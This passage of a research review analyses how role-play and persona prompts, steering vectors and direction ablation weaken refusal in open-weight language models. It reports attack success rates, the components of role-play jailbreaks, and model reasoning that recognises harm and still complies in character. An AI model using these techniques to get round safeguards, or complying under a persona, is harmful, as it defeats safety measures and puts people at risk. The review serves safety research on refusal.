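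The 2024 work had concentrated on the middle stage. To study the first, Lee and colleagues took the projection onto the refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b-it, called it $R$, and computed its gradient at layer 5. The gradient $\nabla_x R$ gives the small change to an early activation $x$ that would raise the later refusal signal most. They compared it with the direction $d_i$ of each sparse feature at that layer:

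$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R.$$

Features with a large positive value should push the model towards refusal, and those with a negative value should push it away from refusal.

They tried this on three requests that the model normally answers: how to hug someone, how to run a lab experiment on a new bacterium, and the question about a client's payment. For the hug request, the highest-scoring feature responded to sexual content, while the features with the most negative scores included one for social gestures and one for farewells. They also found a feature for infectious disease with the bacterium request and one for scams with the payment request.

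The researchers then added individual features only at the prompt's tokens, to change how the model processed the request without directly steering the reply. The model refused and gave reasons that matched the feature. With the infectious disease feature added, for example, it cited a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding the refusal direction also caused refusals, but with more generic reasons. As a check, the researchers added randomly chosen features, which changed the refusal signal less.

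These are case studies. The researchers call the three prompts "very cherry-picked", and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The method works on requests close to the border between refusal and compliance, but the hugging example shows how the model's interpretation of a request can determine whether it refuses. If activating a sexual content feature can make an innocent hug unacceptable, a persona that activated friendliness features might make a doubtful request look innocent. That would be the charitable reading explanation, though the experiment didn't involve personas.

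Most of the other explanations also fit into this sequence. Lost recognition and a charitable reading are both failures in the first stage. A weakened link falls between the first and second stages, where a harm signal exists but little of it reaches the refusal direction. Blocked expression belongs to the third stage, where Zhong and Li place their persona results. Changed valuation doesn't clearly fit, because the account has no step where the model weighs harm against other aims.

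### One refusal direction or many

All of this assumes that there is a single refusal direction. But models also decline harmless requests that are impossible or too vague to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same direction produces every kind of refusal. They assembled 11 sets of prompts, covering categories such as hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, missing information and requests that treat the model as human. For each set, they computed a direction from the last template tokens before the reply.

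In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the typical cosine between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or abilities. Most of the sets shared one pool of harmless comparison prompts, which tends to make directions look more alike, so the directions may differ more than these cosines indicate.

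Steering nevertheless had much the same effect whichever direction the researchers added, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from citing a policy to asking for missing context to gently deflecting.

A small example shows how this could happen. Take two refusal directions, $a = (1, 1, 0)$ and $b = (1, 0, 1)$. Their cosine is 0.5, in the range that Joad and colleagues found. If the first coordinate controls whether the model refuses and the others control the style, adding either direction raises the first coordinate by 1, so both make refusal equally likely. Removal works differently. Deleting the part of $b$ that lies along $a$ gives

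$$(1, 0, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1, 1, 0) = (0.5, -0.5, 1),$$

which leaves half of the shared coordinate in place. A removal can therefore abolish one kind of refusal and only weaken another.

When Joad and colleagues deleted a direction built from safety refusals, the model's safety refusals collapsed, but it still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were vague, were unsupported or treated it as human. Deleting a direction built from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal much more broadly. Many of the sparse refusal features they found were active across categories, and a long tail of others was specific to particular styles or subjects.

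*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar middle position with a different method. It examines how safety fine-tuning shifted activations in Llama 3 8B, and finds one dominant direction that governs refusal and several smaller ones that represent distinct, interpretable features.

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) depart further from the original account in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, where they describe refusal in terms of concept cones. A cone is the set of all vectors that one can build by adding positive amounts of a few basic directions:

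$$C = \{\alpha_1 v_1 + \dots + \alpha_k v_k : \alpha_i \ge 0\}.$$

A cone with one basic direction is a single ray, as in the 2024 account. If there are more, a whole range of directions can control refusal. Subtracting averages finds only one of them, and deleting that one doesn't necessarily delete the rest.

In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) found many more directions, 22 for an instruction to refuse. They trained a probe to tell prompts with the instruction from prompts without it, deleted the direction the probe found, and repeated this with new probes until one could do no better than chance. They then reversed the activations along more and more of these directions and recorded when each of 170 held-out harmful requests first went from refusal to compliance. Requests about fraud, economic harm and cybercrime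 tended to flip after a few directions, while those about physical harm and harassment needed more.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, and each step in the experiment changed more of the activation than the one before, so this result does not establish that there are 22 refusal mechanisms. The directions also track an instruction to refuse rather than a model's own trained refusal. In a separate comparison on maths questions, the multi-direction method had no statistically significant effect on refusal in either Llama-3-8B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whereas a single difference-in-means direction lowered Llama's refusal score by 21.6 points. The variation between kinds of harm is more useful because it suggests that a single intervention won't affect every kind of request equally.

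On this evidence, a single direction works well for controlling whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it doesn't capture everything that refusal involves. That is enough for many persona experiments, but it makes failed ones harder to interpret. If adding a refusal direction doesn't restore refusal under a persona, the persona may be blocking the expression of refusal, or the direction may not fit that kind of refusal.

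### Using the two signals as measures

A refusal reading suits comparisons across subjects, because Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of harm. This is compatible with the differences that Joad and colleagues report, which are largest between safety refusals and other kinds. But a lower reading doesn't always mean that the model will help. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), removing one component of the refusal direction at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B-IT cut formal refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the replies deflected the request without formally refusing, and not all of the remaining 10% were harmful compliance. The test used only 20 prompts, but a persona could easily cause the same kind of shift by making the model decline more softly, so researchers should read the replies as well as measure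 the projection.

Harm readings have the opposite weakness, because no single direction measures every kind of harm equally well. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary from one risk category to another, and *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) treats harmfulness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a subspace made of many subconcepts. The categories still share something, since that subspace has a dominant direction, and steering along it nearly eliminated harmful responses on a jailbreak dataset with a minor loss of usefulness. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory report that followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 training checkpoints, found that the directions for different harms never converged on a single one. It also warns that a direction's accuracy on prompts like those used to build it is often misleading.

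A harm signal may miss many harmful requests even when it is read at the right token. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared detectors at the same false-alarm rate and found that one measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token caught fewer harmful requests than the model's own refusals did.

The dependence on category matters especially for supportive personas. Asking a companion for encouragement to keep drinking every night is very different from asking for help with a cyberattack. A harm direction built from weapons and hacking prompts might give the drinking request a low score even without a persona. A researcher who measured it only under the supportive persona would then wrongly conclude that the persona had erased recognition. The direction should be built from requests about the same kind of harm, and it should separate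 them from harmless requests when no persona is present.

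## Matched prompts: where role-play weakens the harm signal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether role-play erases a model's recognition of harm. For every harmful request, they wrote a benign one with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output, but without the harmful goal. They then measured how much the model's activations differ between the two requests, with and without role-play.

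The experiments used 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, two standard test sets, and four open-weight models: Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The four role-plays give the model a professional job in an academic, military, security-testing or historical setting. Each combines a persona (the role and the assignment), a scenario that frames the request, and a suffix that sets out the task, the rules and the answer format. All of this goes in the user's message, and the request stays plainly visible there.

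### Retention at the request, transfer at the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues measure how much of the plain contrast between harmful requests and their twins remains inside the role-play. Their score is $\rho = \delta \cdot r / \lVert r \rVert^2$, where $r$ is the plain contrast, used as the reference, and $\delta$ is the contrast inside the role-play. They call the score harmfulness retention when it is averaged over the request tokens and refusal transfer when it is taken at the answer-start tokens. Each position has its own reference.

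Suppose the reference at the request tokens is $(4, 0)$ and the role-play contrast is $(3, 1)$. Retention is $(3 \times 4 + 1 \times 0)/16 = 0.75$. The second coordinate doesn't affect the result because the plain prompts showed no contrast along it. If the answer-start tokens have the same reference but a role-play contrast of only $(0.4, 0.8)$, transfer is $1.6/16 = 0.1$.

A score can drop because the contrast has shrunk or because it has turned, and it equals the product of the two effects:

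$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert}{\lVert r \rVert} \times \cos(\delta, r).$$

In the example, retention is $0.79 \times 0.95$ and transfer is $0.22 \times 0.45$, so the answer-start contrast has become shorter and changed direction. The measured results are similar. In Llama on AdvBench, the request contrast kept 99% of its length and had a cosine of 0.81 with its reference, while the answer-start contrast kept 29% and had a cosine of 0.47.

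### Results in four models

The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of plain requests, depending on the model and the test set. Under role-play, the rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over the four role-plays. The table gives the AdvBench results, with scores averaged over the last quarter of each model's layers. The model refused "reversed" requests only when they were plain, and refused "kept" requests both with and without role-play.

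| Model | Refusal, plain | Refusal, role-play | Retention, reversed | Transfer, reversed | Transfer, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 0.76 | 0.07 | none kept |

Retention was about 0.74 to 0.83 when refusal survived the role-play, and much the same when it didn't. Transfer, however, was two to three times as high when refusal survived. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher transfer scores. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern safety-relay attenuation, meaning that the contrast stays strong at the request but weakens where the answer begins.

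Some of the "kept" groups are very small. Llama kept its refusal on only 4 AdvBench requests in the academic role-play, compared with 64 in the historical one. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with one shared reference for both groups, leaving out role-plays with fewer than 5, 10 or 20 kept refusals. The gap in transfer remained every time.

The effect also appeared in Llama-3.1-70B, where the security-testing role-play raised harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. It appeared again with role-play prompts generated by other language models. Even when Qwen3 was allowed to reason before answering, its harmful compliance under role-play stayed at 91.1% on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench.

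### What the two scores can show

Low transfer is weak evidence for any particular cause. Zhao and colleagues found that the answer-start tokens reflect what the model is about to do. With plain prompts, the model is about to refuse the harmful request and answer its harmless twin, so the contrast between them is large. If role-play makes the model answer both, the contrast would have to shrink, whether the cause is a weak link, a changed interpretation or something else.

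Retention is the more useful score for deciding between explanations, because it should have collapsed if the model had stopped recognizing harm, and it didn't. But the score needs careful interpretation because Chowdhury and colleagues average over all the request tokens. A harmful request and its benign twin contain different words, so some of the contrast must come from vocabulary, and a model could keep that part while no longer judging the request to be harmful. Averaging also dilutes the contribution of the instruction's last token, the one position where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reliably grouped by harmfulness.

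The other reason is that the suffix comes after the request, so it can't affect the request tokens. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that the architecture partly guarantees high retention. The persona and most of the scenario come before the request and could have changed how the model processed it. Much of the contrast survived them, which is real evidence of retention, although the contrast reflects a mixture of wording and harm.

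### Repairing and removing the contrast

To test whether the answer-start activations influence refusal, the researchers edited them. Their repair takes the missing part of the contrast, $r - \delta$, scales it by $\alpha$, and adds it to the activations for harmful role-play prompts at a single layer. In the example, the missing part is $(4, 0) - (0.4, 0.8) = (3.6, -0.8)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the repair restores the contrast to $(4, 0)$, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it overshoots to $(5.8, -0.4)$.

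At the best settings, repair restored refusal in 100% of Llama's reversed cases in all four role-plays. The best results for Gemma and Qwen2.5 ranged from 71% to 100%, depending on the role-play and the test set. Qwen3's results varied widely. On AdvBench, repair raised its refusal rate by 99.2 points in the security-testing role-play but by only 0.2 points in the military one.

The opposite test takes plain harmful requests and removes the part of each answer-start activation that lies along the reference. After this edit, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of the requests they had previously refused. However, the strongest results came from $\alpha$ between 2 and 3, and any value above 1 reverses the component. If an activation has a component of 5 along the reference, $\alpha = 1$ reduces it to 0 and $\alpha = 2$ turns it into −5. The 96.8% result therefore shows that reversing the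 component can stop refusal, but it doesn't establish that refusal depends on the component. In Qwen3, even an $\alpha$ of 2.5 lowered refusal on AdvBench by at most 6.4 points.

Chowdhury and colleagues call both tests exploratory. They built the directions from the same requests they used for testing, and the figures above are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength. At most, the tests show that the answer-start activations can control refusal.

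### The cost in benign requests

The repair test covered only harmful requests, so it can't show whether the edit would also make a model refuse harmless ones. A related experiment gives some idea, because it applied the same push to harmful requests and their benign twins. The researchers calculated how adding one part of the role-play, such as the scenario, moves the average answer-start activation, then pushed activations in the opposite direction. They evaluated the push on requests they hadn't used to calculate it, though most of these had appeared in earlier stages of the project.

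Undoing the scenario's shift, with the suffix present and no persona, changed the rates by this many points:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of benign twins |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +0.3 |

The edit made Gemma refuse almost everything and didn't restore its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But its replies to the harmless ones were already poor. In the military role-play, an automated judge rated only 9.3% of Gemma's replies to benign twins as useful before the edit, and 81.8% as repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. After the edit, the useful share rose above 40% because many refusals included safe help.

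The judge also labelled 32% to 43% of the unedited replies to benign twins as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues can't tell how much of this is judging error and how much is the models producing harmful content that nobody requested. If the models did produce it, the role-play itself prompted harmful content, and the contrast at the answer-start tokens may have shrunk partly because the benign prompts had become more like the harmful ones.

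Patching was more selective. In Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of three attention heads at layer 15 with those from the same request without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusal of benign twins rose by only 0.4 points. Replacing random groups of other heads did not reproduce the drop. So a narrow edit can restore many refusals of harmful requests with almost no increase in refusals of benign ones, but the benign replies were so poor that it's hard to tell whether the model stayed useful.

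### Persona, scenario and suffix in all eight combinations

A role-play prompt mixes a persona with other instructions, so its total effect can't be credited to the persona. Chowdhury and colleagues separated the three parts by testing every combination of them on 457 request pairs. These are the average rates for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

| Parts present | Refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
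| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and suffix | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and suffix | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Together, the three parts raise harmful compliance by 66 points, while their separate effects add up to about 22. Counting refusals isn't enough to measure harmful compliance, because some replies neither refuse nor give real help. In the table, persona plus scenario and scenario plus suffix have almost identical refusal rates, but their harmful compliance differs by 15 points.

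With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the suffix raises harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the suffix to the scenario raises it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raises it by only 12.4. This comparison understates the persona's effect because the persona is added last, when harmful compliance is already high and has less room to rise. In the three-model results, the persona adds 24.5 points when only the suffix is present and 31.2 when only the scenario is.

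A fairer way to divide the credit is to average each part's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them. For the three models in the table, this gives the persona about 15 of the 66 points (nearly a quarter), the scenario 24 and the suffix 27.

The estimate of 12.4 for the persona's contribution is also fragile. The judge marked about 16% of all replies in this experiment as uncertain. If every uncertain or unclassified reply were counted in the least favourable way, the persona's contribution could be negative, while those of the scenario and the suffix would stay positive. Such a large systematic error seems unlikely.

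The row with the persona alone may be the most relevant to persona instructions in general. Giving the model only a professional role raised harmful compliance by less than 4 points. Even that small change could come from adding any text at all, since the test has no neutral passage of similar length as a control.

The results of the internal edits are also consistent with the persona adding little once the other parts of the prompt were present. Undoing the persona's average internal shift lowered harmful compliance by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and had almost no effect in either Qwen model.

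### How far this favours a weakened link

A design flaw affects the retention and transfer scores. The plain prompts included a system message with the standard line telling the model it is a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts had no system message. That line is itself a persona instruction, so the role-play prompts removed one persona as well as adding another. Gemma's chat template has no place for a system message, so neither of its conditions had one, and it shows the same pattern as the other models (0.80 for retention and 0.11 for transfer). The eight-way test also kept the system message constant, and refusal still fell from 78.0% to 4.4%. The missing line therefore can't explain most of the change in behaviour, but it could still have contributed to the internal scores in Llama and the Qwen models.

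This evidence counts against the simple form of lost recognition, in which the model treats the request as harmless from the start. If the harm signal had never formed, retention should have been near zero. A weakened link fits better, because the contrast was present at the request and mostly missing at the answer.

It is harder to rule out that the role-plays made the requests seem legitimate, since all four give a professional reason for asking. Given such a reason, a model might still detect every alarming word and keep a high retention score, but treat this particular user as entitled to an answer. The experiment doesn't measure how the model interpreted the request.

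The results are some evidence against blocked expression, in which a refusal signal forms normally and late layers suppress it. Zhong and Li argue for late suppression in two of the same models, but they induced personas by steering. If late layers were blocking refusal here, adding the missing contrast early should have failed, but in Llama this repair worked best at layers 10 and 11 of 32. With the automatically generated role-plays, transfer also averaged below 0.1 across all layers, which makes a strong refusal signal in the middle layers unlikely. Written role-play and steered personas may defeat refusal in different ways.

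Chowdhury and colleagues don't claim to have found the circuit that connects harm to refusal. They tried to work out what the three influential heads in Llama respond to, but the effect changed with the exact wording of the instructions. They also tested whether the components that mattered for the suffix act through one another, and found no evidence that they do. It is still unclear whether the patches restore refusal through the contrast that the transfer score measures.

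Another limit is that none of these experiments used a warm or validating persona. A professional role gives the model a reason why the request might be legitimate, whereas a supportive persona encourages it to please the person asking. There is no reason to expect both to act at the same point.

### Reasoning that mentions the risk

Another way to look for harm recognition is to read the reasoning that some models write before answering. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 80 fictional personas at four moral levels, from heroes to villains, and matched each persona with five harmful tasks. They tested the tasks without a persona, with the persona added, and with the request rewritten as a scene in the character's world.

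Personas moved compliance in both directions. Without a persona, Qwen3-32B complied with 57.9% of the tasks. In the rewritten scenes, it complied with 16.0% as a hero and 86.0% as a villain. The task sets assigned to heroes and villains had the same compliance rate without a persona, so the gap wasn't simply due to heroes getting tasks that were easier to refuse.

Adding only the persona took Qwen3-32B to 40.0% for heroes and 89.9% for villains, a much larger effect than the professional persona had on its own in the eight-way test. The two studies used different models and tasks, but the character's morals probably matter too, because a job title doesn't specify whether the character would mind causing harm.

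An automated judge then read the reasoning for the villain scenes. It checked whether the model had identified the request as harmful and whether it had argued that it must comply to stay true to the character.

| Model | Identified the harm | Argued from character | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.1% | 93.9% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.0% | 92.0% | 86.0% |
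| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.9% | 17.2% | 4.0% |

Qin and colleagues summarize this by saying that models recognized the harm and then rationalized complying in 92% of successful villain attacks. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table. If Qwen3-32B identified the harm in 66% of cases and complied in 86%, then it can have recognized the harm in at most 77% of the cases where it complied. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest recognition rate, but it nearly always refused.

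Even so, the three compliant models often recognized harm without refusing under villain personas. Qwen3-32B identified the harm in 66% of cases and complied in 86%, so it must have done both in at least 52%. The corresponding minimum is 47% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 28% for Qwen3-8B. But in a third to almost half of the cases, these models wrote nothing that the judge counted as recognizing harm, and we can't tell from the text whether they missed the harm or just didn't mention it.

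The reasoning contains information about the decision, since a judge shown only the reasoning predicted, with 93.5% agreement, whether the model would comply. That doesn't prove the written argument caused the compliance, and Qin and colleagues treat the text as a proxy for the model's hidden states. If the arguments are a fair guide, they suggest changed valuation as much as a weakened link, because the model identifies the harm and then ranks loyalty to the character above it.

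Models can also recognize harm and still help when they have not been given a persona. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often open-weight models identified a practice as wrong and still gave guidance on it. The rate ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance. Personas may be widening a gap between recognizing harm and refusing to help that already exists for some kinds of harm.

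### Training the two signals to move together

If role-play works by separating recognition from refusal, training a model to keep them together should help. *HARC*, by Chua and colleagues at Microsoft and two Chinese universities, tries this in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers first measured the harmfulness and refusal directions under three types of successful attack. In Llama, the readings in the late layers were:

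| Attack | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request persuasively | Below harmless prompts | High |
| Hiding the request in code | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts |

The persona result agrees with the matched-prompt study, though it comes from a different method and uses a persona that asks the model to act as an unrestricted AI. The other two attacks look more like cases where the model fails to recognize harm, although with rewriting it may instead be reading the request charitably. The weakened link therefore doesn't explain how attacks succeed in general. In Qwen, the separation under persona framing was less clean, and readings on both directions were moderate to high.

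*HARC* also measured activations while the models were writing their harmful replies. Under persona framing and rewriting, the harm reading was as high as for ordinary harmful text. The researchers interpret this as the model recognizing what it is producing. But the harmful words are already in the context by then, so a high reading may reflect those words as much as any judgement about them.

The training adjusts a small set of added weights. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

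$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $m$ is a target level. With $m = 0.5$, a persona attack that gives $p_{\text{harm}} = 0.6$ and $p_{\text{ref}} = 0.1$ has a loss of $0 + 0.4$, all of it from the missing refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the loss penalizes any positive reading on either direction. Similar terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the reply, and further terms teach explicit refusals and protect the model's other abilities.

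With *HARC*, average attack success fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it only to 15.7% and 25.7%. The fine-tuned models also refused far more harmless XSTest prompts. In Llama, the refusal rate on these prompts rose from 10.9% to 23.9% with fine-tuning but fell to 3.5% with *HARC*. Making a model more willing to refuse would normally increase refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, so *HARC* seems to have made the models better at telling the two apart.

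The training result is weaker evidence about why personas work. The loss raises the two readings separately and has no term that makes one depend on the other, so the training might succeed by strengthening both signals without repairing a link between them. The attack success figures also don't cover persona framing. The closest attack they cover uses nested fiction, and its success rate fell from 24.5% to 1.0% in Llama and from 63.7% to 1.0% in Qwen. For persona framing, the researchers show only that activations moved towards those of plain harmful requests after training.

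Anyone with access to the weights can also remove the defence by training the model on about 160 harmful examples. The defence also depends on a harm signal. Requests hidden in code, which produced almost no harm signal, still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen. The same would apply to a supportive persona if it removed the signal entirely.

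## Steering experiments: pushing a model towards a persona

Written role-play mixes a persona with other instructions, so researchers also study personas by steering, which leaves the prompt unchanged and lets them choose the layer and strength. But steering can put a model into a state that no written persona would produce. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 3.8% of harmful requests when a system prompt gave it a conscientious, agreeable persona, and with 81.8% when a steering vector was used instead.

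### A compliant persona, added at layer 20

Zhong and Li computed a direction for a "compliant" persona in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They wrote eight system prompts that tell the model to answer every question in full, and eight that tell it to withhold information, deflect or refuse. They paired each prompt with 15 questions and kept about 200 good examples of each kind. To get the direction, they took the average activations at the last prompt token for the compliant examples and subtracted the average for the others. They added this vector at layer 20 while the models responded to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set.

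Steering reduced refusal from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. However, only 42.2% of the steered Llama's replies were classed as harmful. The other 56.2% were "degenerate", meaning they contained no stock refusal phrase and neither of two safety classifiers flagged them. Zhong and Li describe such replies as typically incoherent or off-topic. Some may be refusals in unusual words, since 25.9% of Qwen's replies were degenerate before any steering, and an ordinary chat model is unlikely to produce nonsense for a quarter of requests. Both steered models answered 50 benign questions coherently, so steering hadn't made them incoherent in general.

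The "persona" vector may separate answering from refusing as much as it separates one character from another, because half of the prompts behind it instruct the model to refuse or evade. However, Zhong and Li report that the vector is close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine at layer 20 of −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. It is also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis (cosines of 0.10 and 0.13), so the two are different directions.

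These cosines are small but not negligible. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 0.016$ in magnitude, and −0.180 is more than ten times as large. Joad and colleagues also found that refusal has more than one direction, so a vector could be nearly perpendicular to the measured one and still overlap with others.

Zhong and Li conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the loss of refusal, but the amount of cancellation is the cosine between the persona vector and the refusal direction multiplied by the length of the added vector. Llama's persona vector has a length of 4.9 before rescaling, and they added it at a strength of 3. If rescaling left the length about the same, the added vector was about 15 long and reduced the projection onto the refusal direction by $0.18 \times 15 = 2.7$. Whether that is a large reduction depends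 on how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along that direction.

### What each layer can show

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona blocks the expression of refusal in the late layers, the last of Lee and colleagues' three stages. Their evidence comes from adding the persona at layer 20 and trying to restore refusal at different layers. These are the refusal rates:

| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
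|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, its direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, its direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, its direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, its direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |
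| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |

The recovery to 96.8% at layer 20 looks like the best evidence in the table, but it follows almost automatically from the design. The persona goes in at layer 20, and the removal comes immediately afterwards at the same layer. Write $x$ for the activation before the push, $\hat v$ for the persona direction and $a$ for the length of the push. The two steps together give

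$$(x + a\hat v) - \big[(x + a\hat v)\cdot \hat v\big]\hat v = x - (x \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Removing the component along $\hat v$ also removes the push $a$. With $\hat v = (1, 0)$, an activation of $(2, 5)$ and a push of 15, steering gives $(17, 5)$ and removal then gives $(0, 5)$, the same as removal without steering. So 96.8% is the refusal rate of an unsteered model without its natural component along the persona direction. The model can evidently refuse without that component, but this doesn't show that layer 20 has a special role in refusal.

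The failure at layer 18 is just as uninformative, because removal there comes before the push and so can't delete it. Zhong and Li describe a late window in which removal works, but that window starts at layer 20 only because the push starts there.

Adding refusal at layer 14 also comes before the push, but the order alone doesn't explain why it fails, since the residual stream carries the added vector past layer 20. The judges' scores for the replies conflict, which weakens the case for late blocking as the explanation. In Llama, the safety classifier Llama Guard flagged 98.1% of these replies as unsafe, but the StrongREJECT classifier gave them an average of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o, which scored how much harmful information they leaked on a scale from 0 to 3, gave them an average of 0.01. The scores for Qwen conflict in the same way. A reply counted as harmful if either classifier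 flagged it, so Llama Guard accounts for nearly all of the 95.8% of Llama's replies that counted as harmful in this condition.

Replies that contain almost no harmful information aren't harmful compliance. Adding the refusal vector this early may have disrupted the text instead of pushing the model towards refusal, and another comparison supports that explanation. Removing the persona at layer 22 restored Llama's refusal rate to 85.9%, but also adding the refusal vector at layer 14 reduced it to 31.9%. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce its own failure, and they base their claim on the removals instead.

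The removals at layers 22 and 24 do give evidence about timing. Two layers have already processed the steered activations by layer 22, yet removing the persona direction there still restores most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's. Whatever the model needs to refuse must therefore have survived until then. At layer 24, the same removal restores about half of Llama's refusals and few of Qwen's, so the layers in between have apparently begun to turn the push into changes that removing one direction doesn't undo. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect, so the recovery isn't a side effect of removing just any direction, although a random direction would contain hardly any of the push anyway.

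So changes in late layers can prevent a refusal even when the earlier layers' processing would normally lead to one. But steering at layer 20 doesn't affect the layers before it, so they process the request normally. A system prompt acts from the first layer and could disrupt harm recognition long before layer 20, which this experiment could not detect.

It also lacks a control that adds a random vector of the same length, which would show how much refusal any large push removes. And it doesn't test whether warmth affects refusal. Zhong and Li built vectors for eight other traits, including "supportive" and "nurturing", and found that the kind ones made replies more emotionally attuned while the unkind ones made them more hostile. But they ran the refusal test only on the compliant vector.

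### Twenty-five personalities, prompted and steered

*Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares written and steered versions of the same personas. It draws on the Big Five traits that psychologists commonly use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Ten of the 25 personas are high or low on one trait, ten combine several, four represent manipulative or callous characters, and one is neutral.

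The researchers made three versions of each persona. The first was a system prompt of about 50 words, built around a list of adjectives. The second added five harmless example exchanges in character. The third used steering: for each trait, the researchers took 200 pairs of sentences, one from each end of the scale, and computed a difference-in-means direction of length one. In Llama, they added this direction to every token at layers 8 to 15. For personas with several traits, they added several directions at once. They tested the personas on about 380 harmful requests, with Llama Guard as the main judge.

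The table shows average harmful compliance over the 24 non-neutral personas, with the neutral system prompt for comparison.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Prompt plus examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 5.9% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 22.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 23.0% | 3.5% |

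Steering is by far the most dangerous method in Llama, while a plain system prompt is the most dangerous in the other three models. Part of the benefit of the examples does not come from personas, since neutral examples with no persona gave 2.8% in Llama, slightly less than the neutral prompt.

The written single-trait prompts follow one template, so differences between their results must come from the adjectives. In Llama, a careless, disorganized persona gave 41.4% harmful compliance, although nothing in its description is malicious. A sympathetic, kind, warm persona, the closest of the 25 to a supportive one, gave only 2.7%. The warm persona's rate was also slightly below the neutral prompt's in Gemma, at 7.0%, but above it in the two Qwen models, at 10.2% and 10.3%. The ranking of written personas by harmful compliance was fairly similar across the four models, with rank correlations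 between 0.71 and 0.96.

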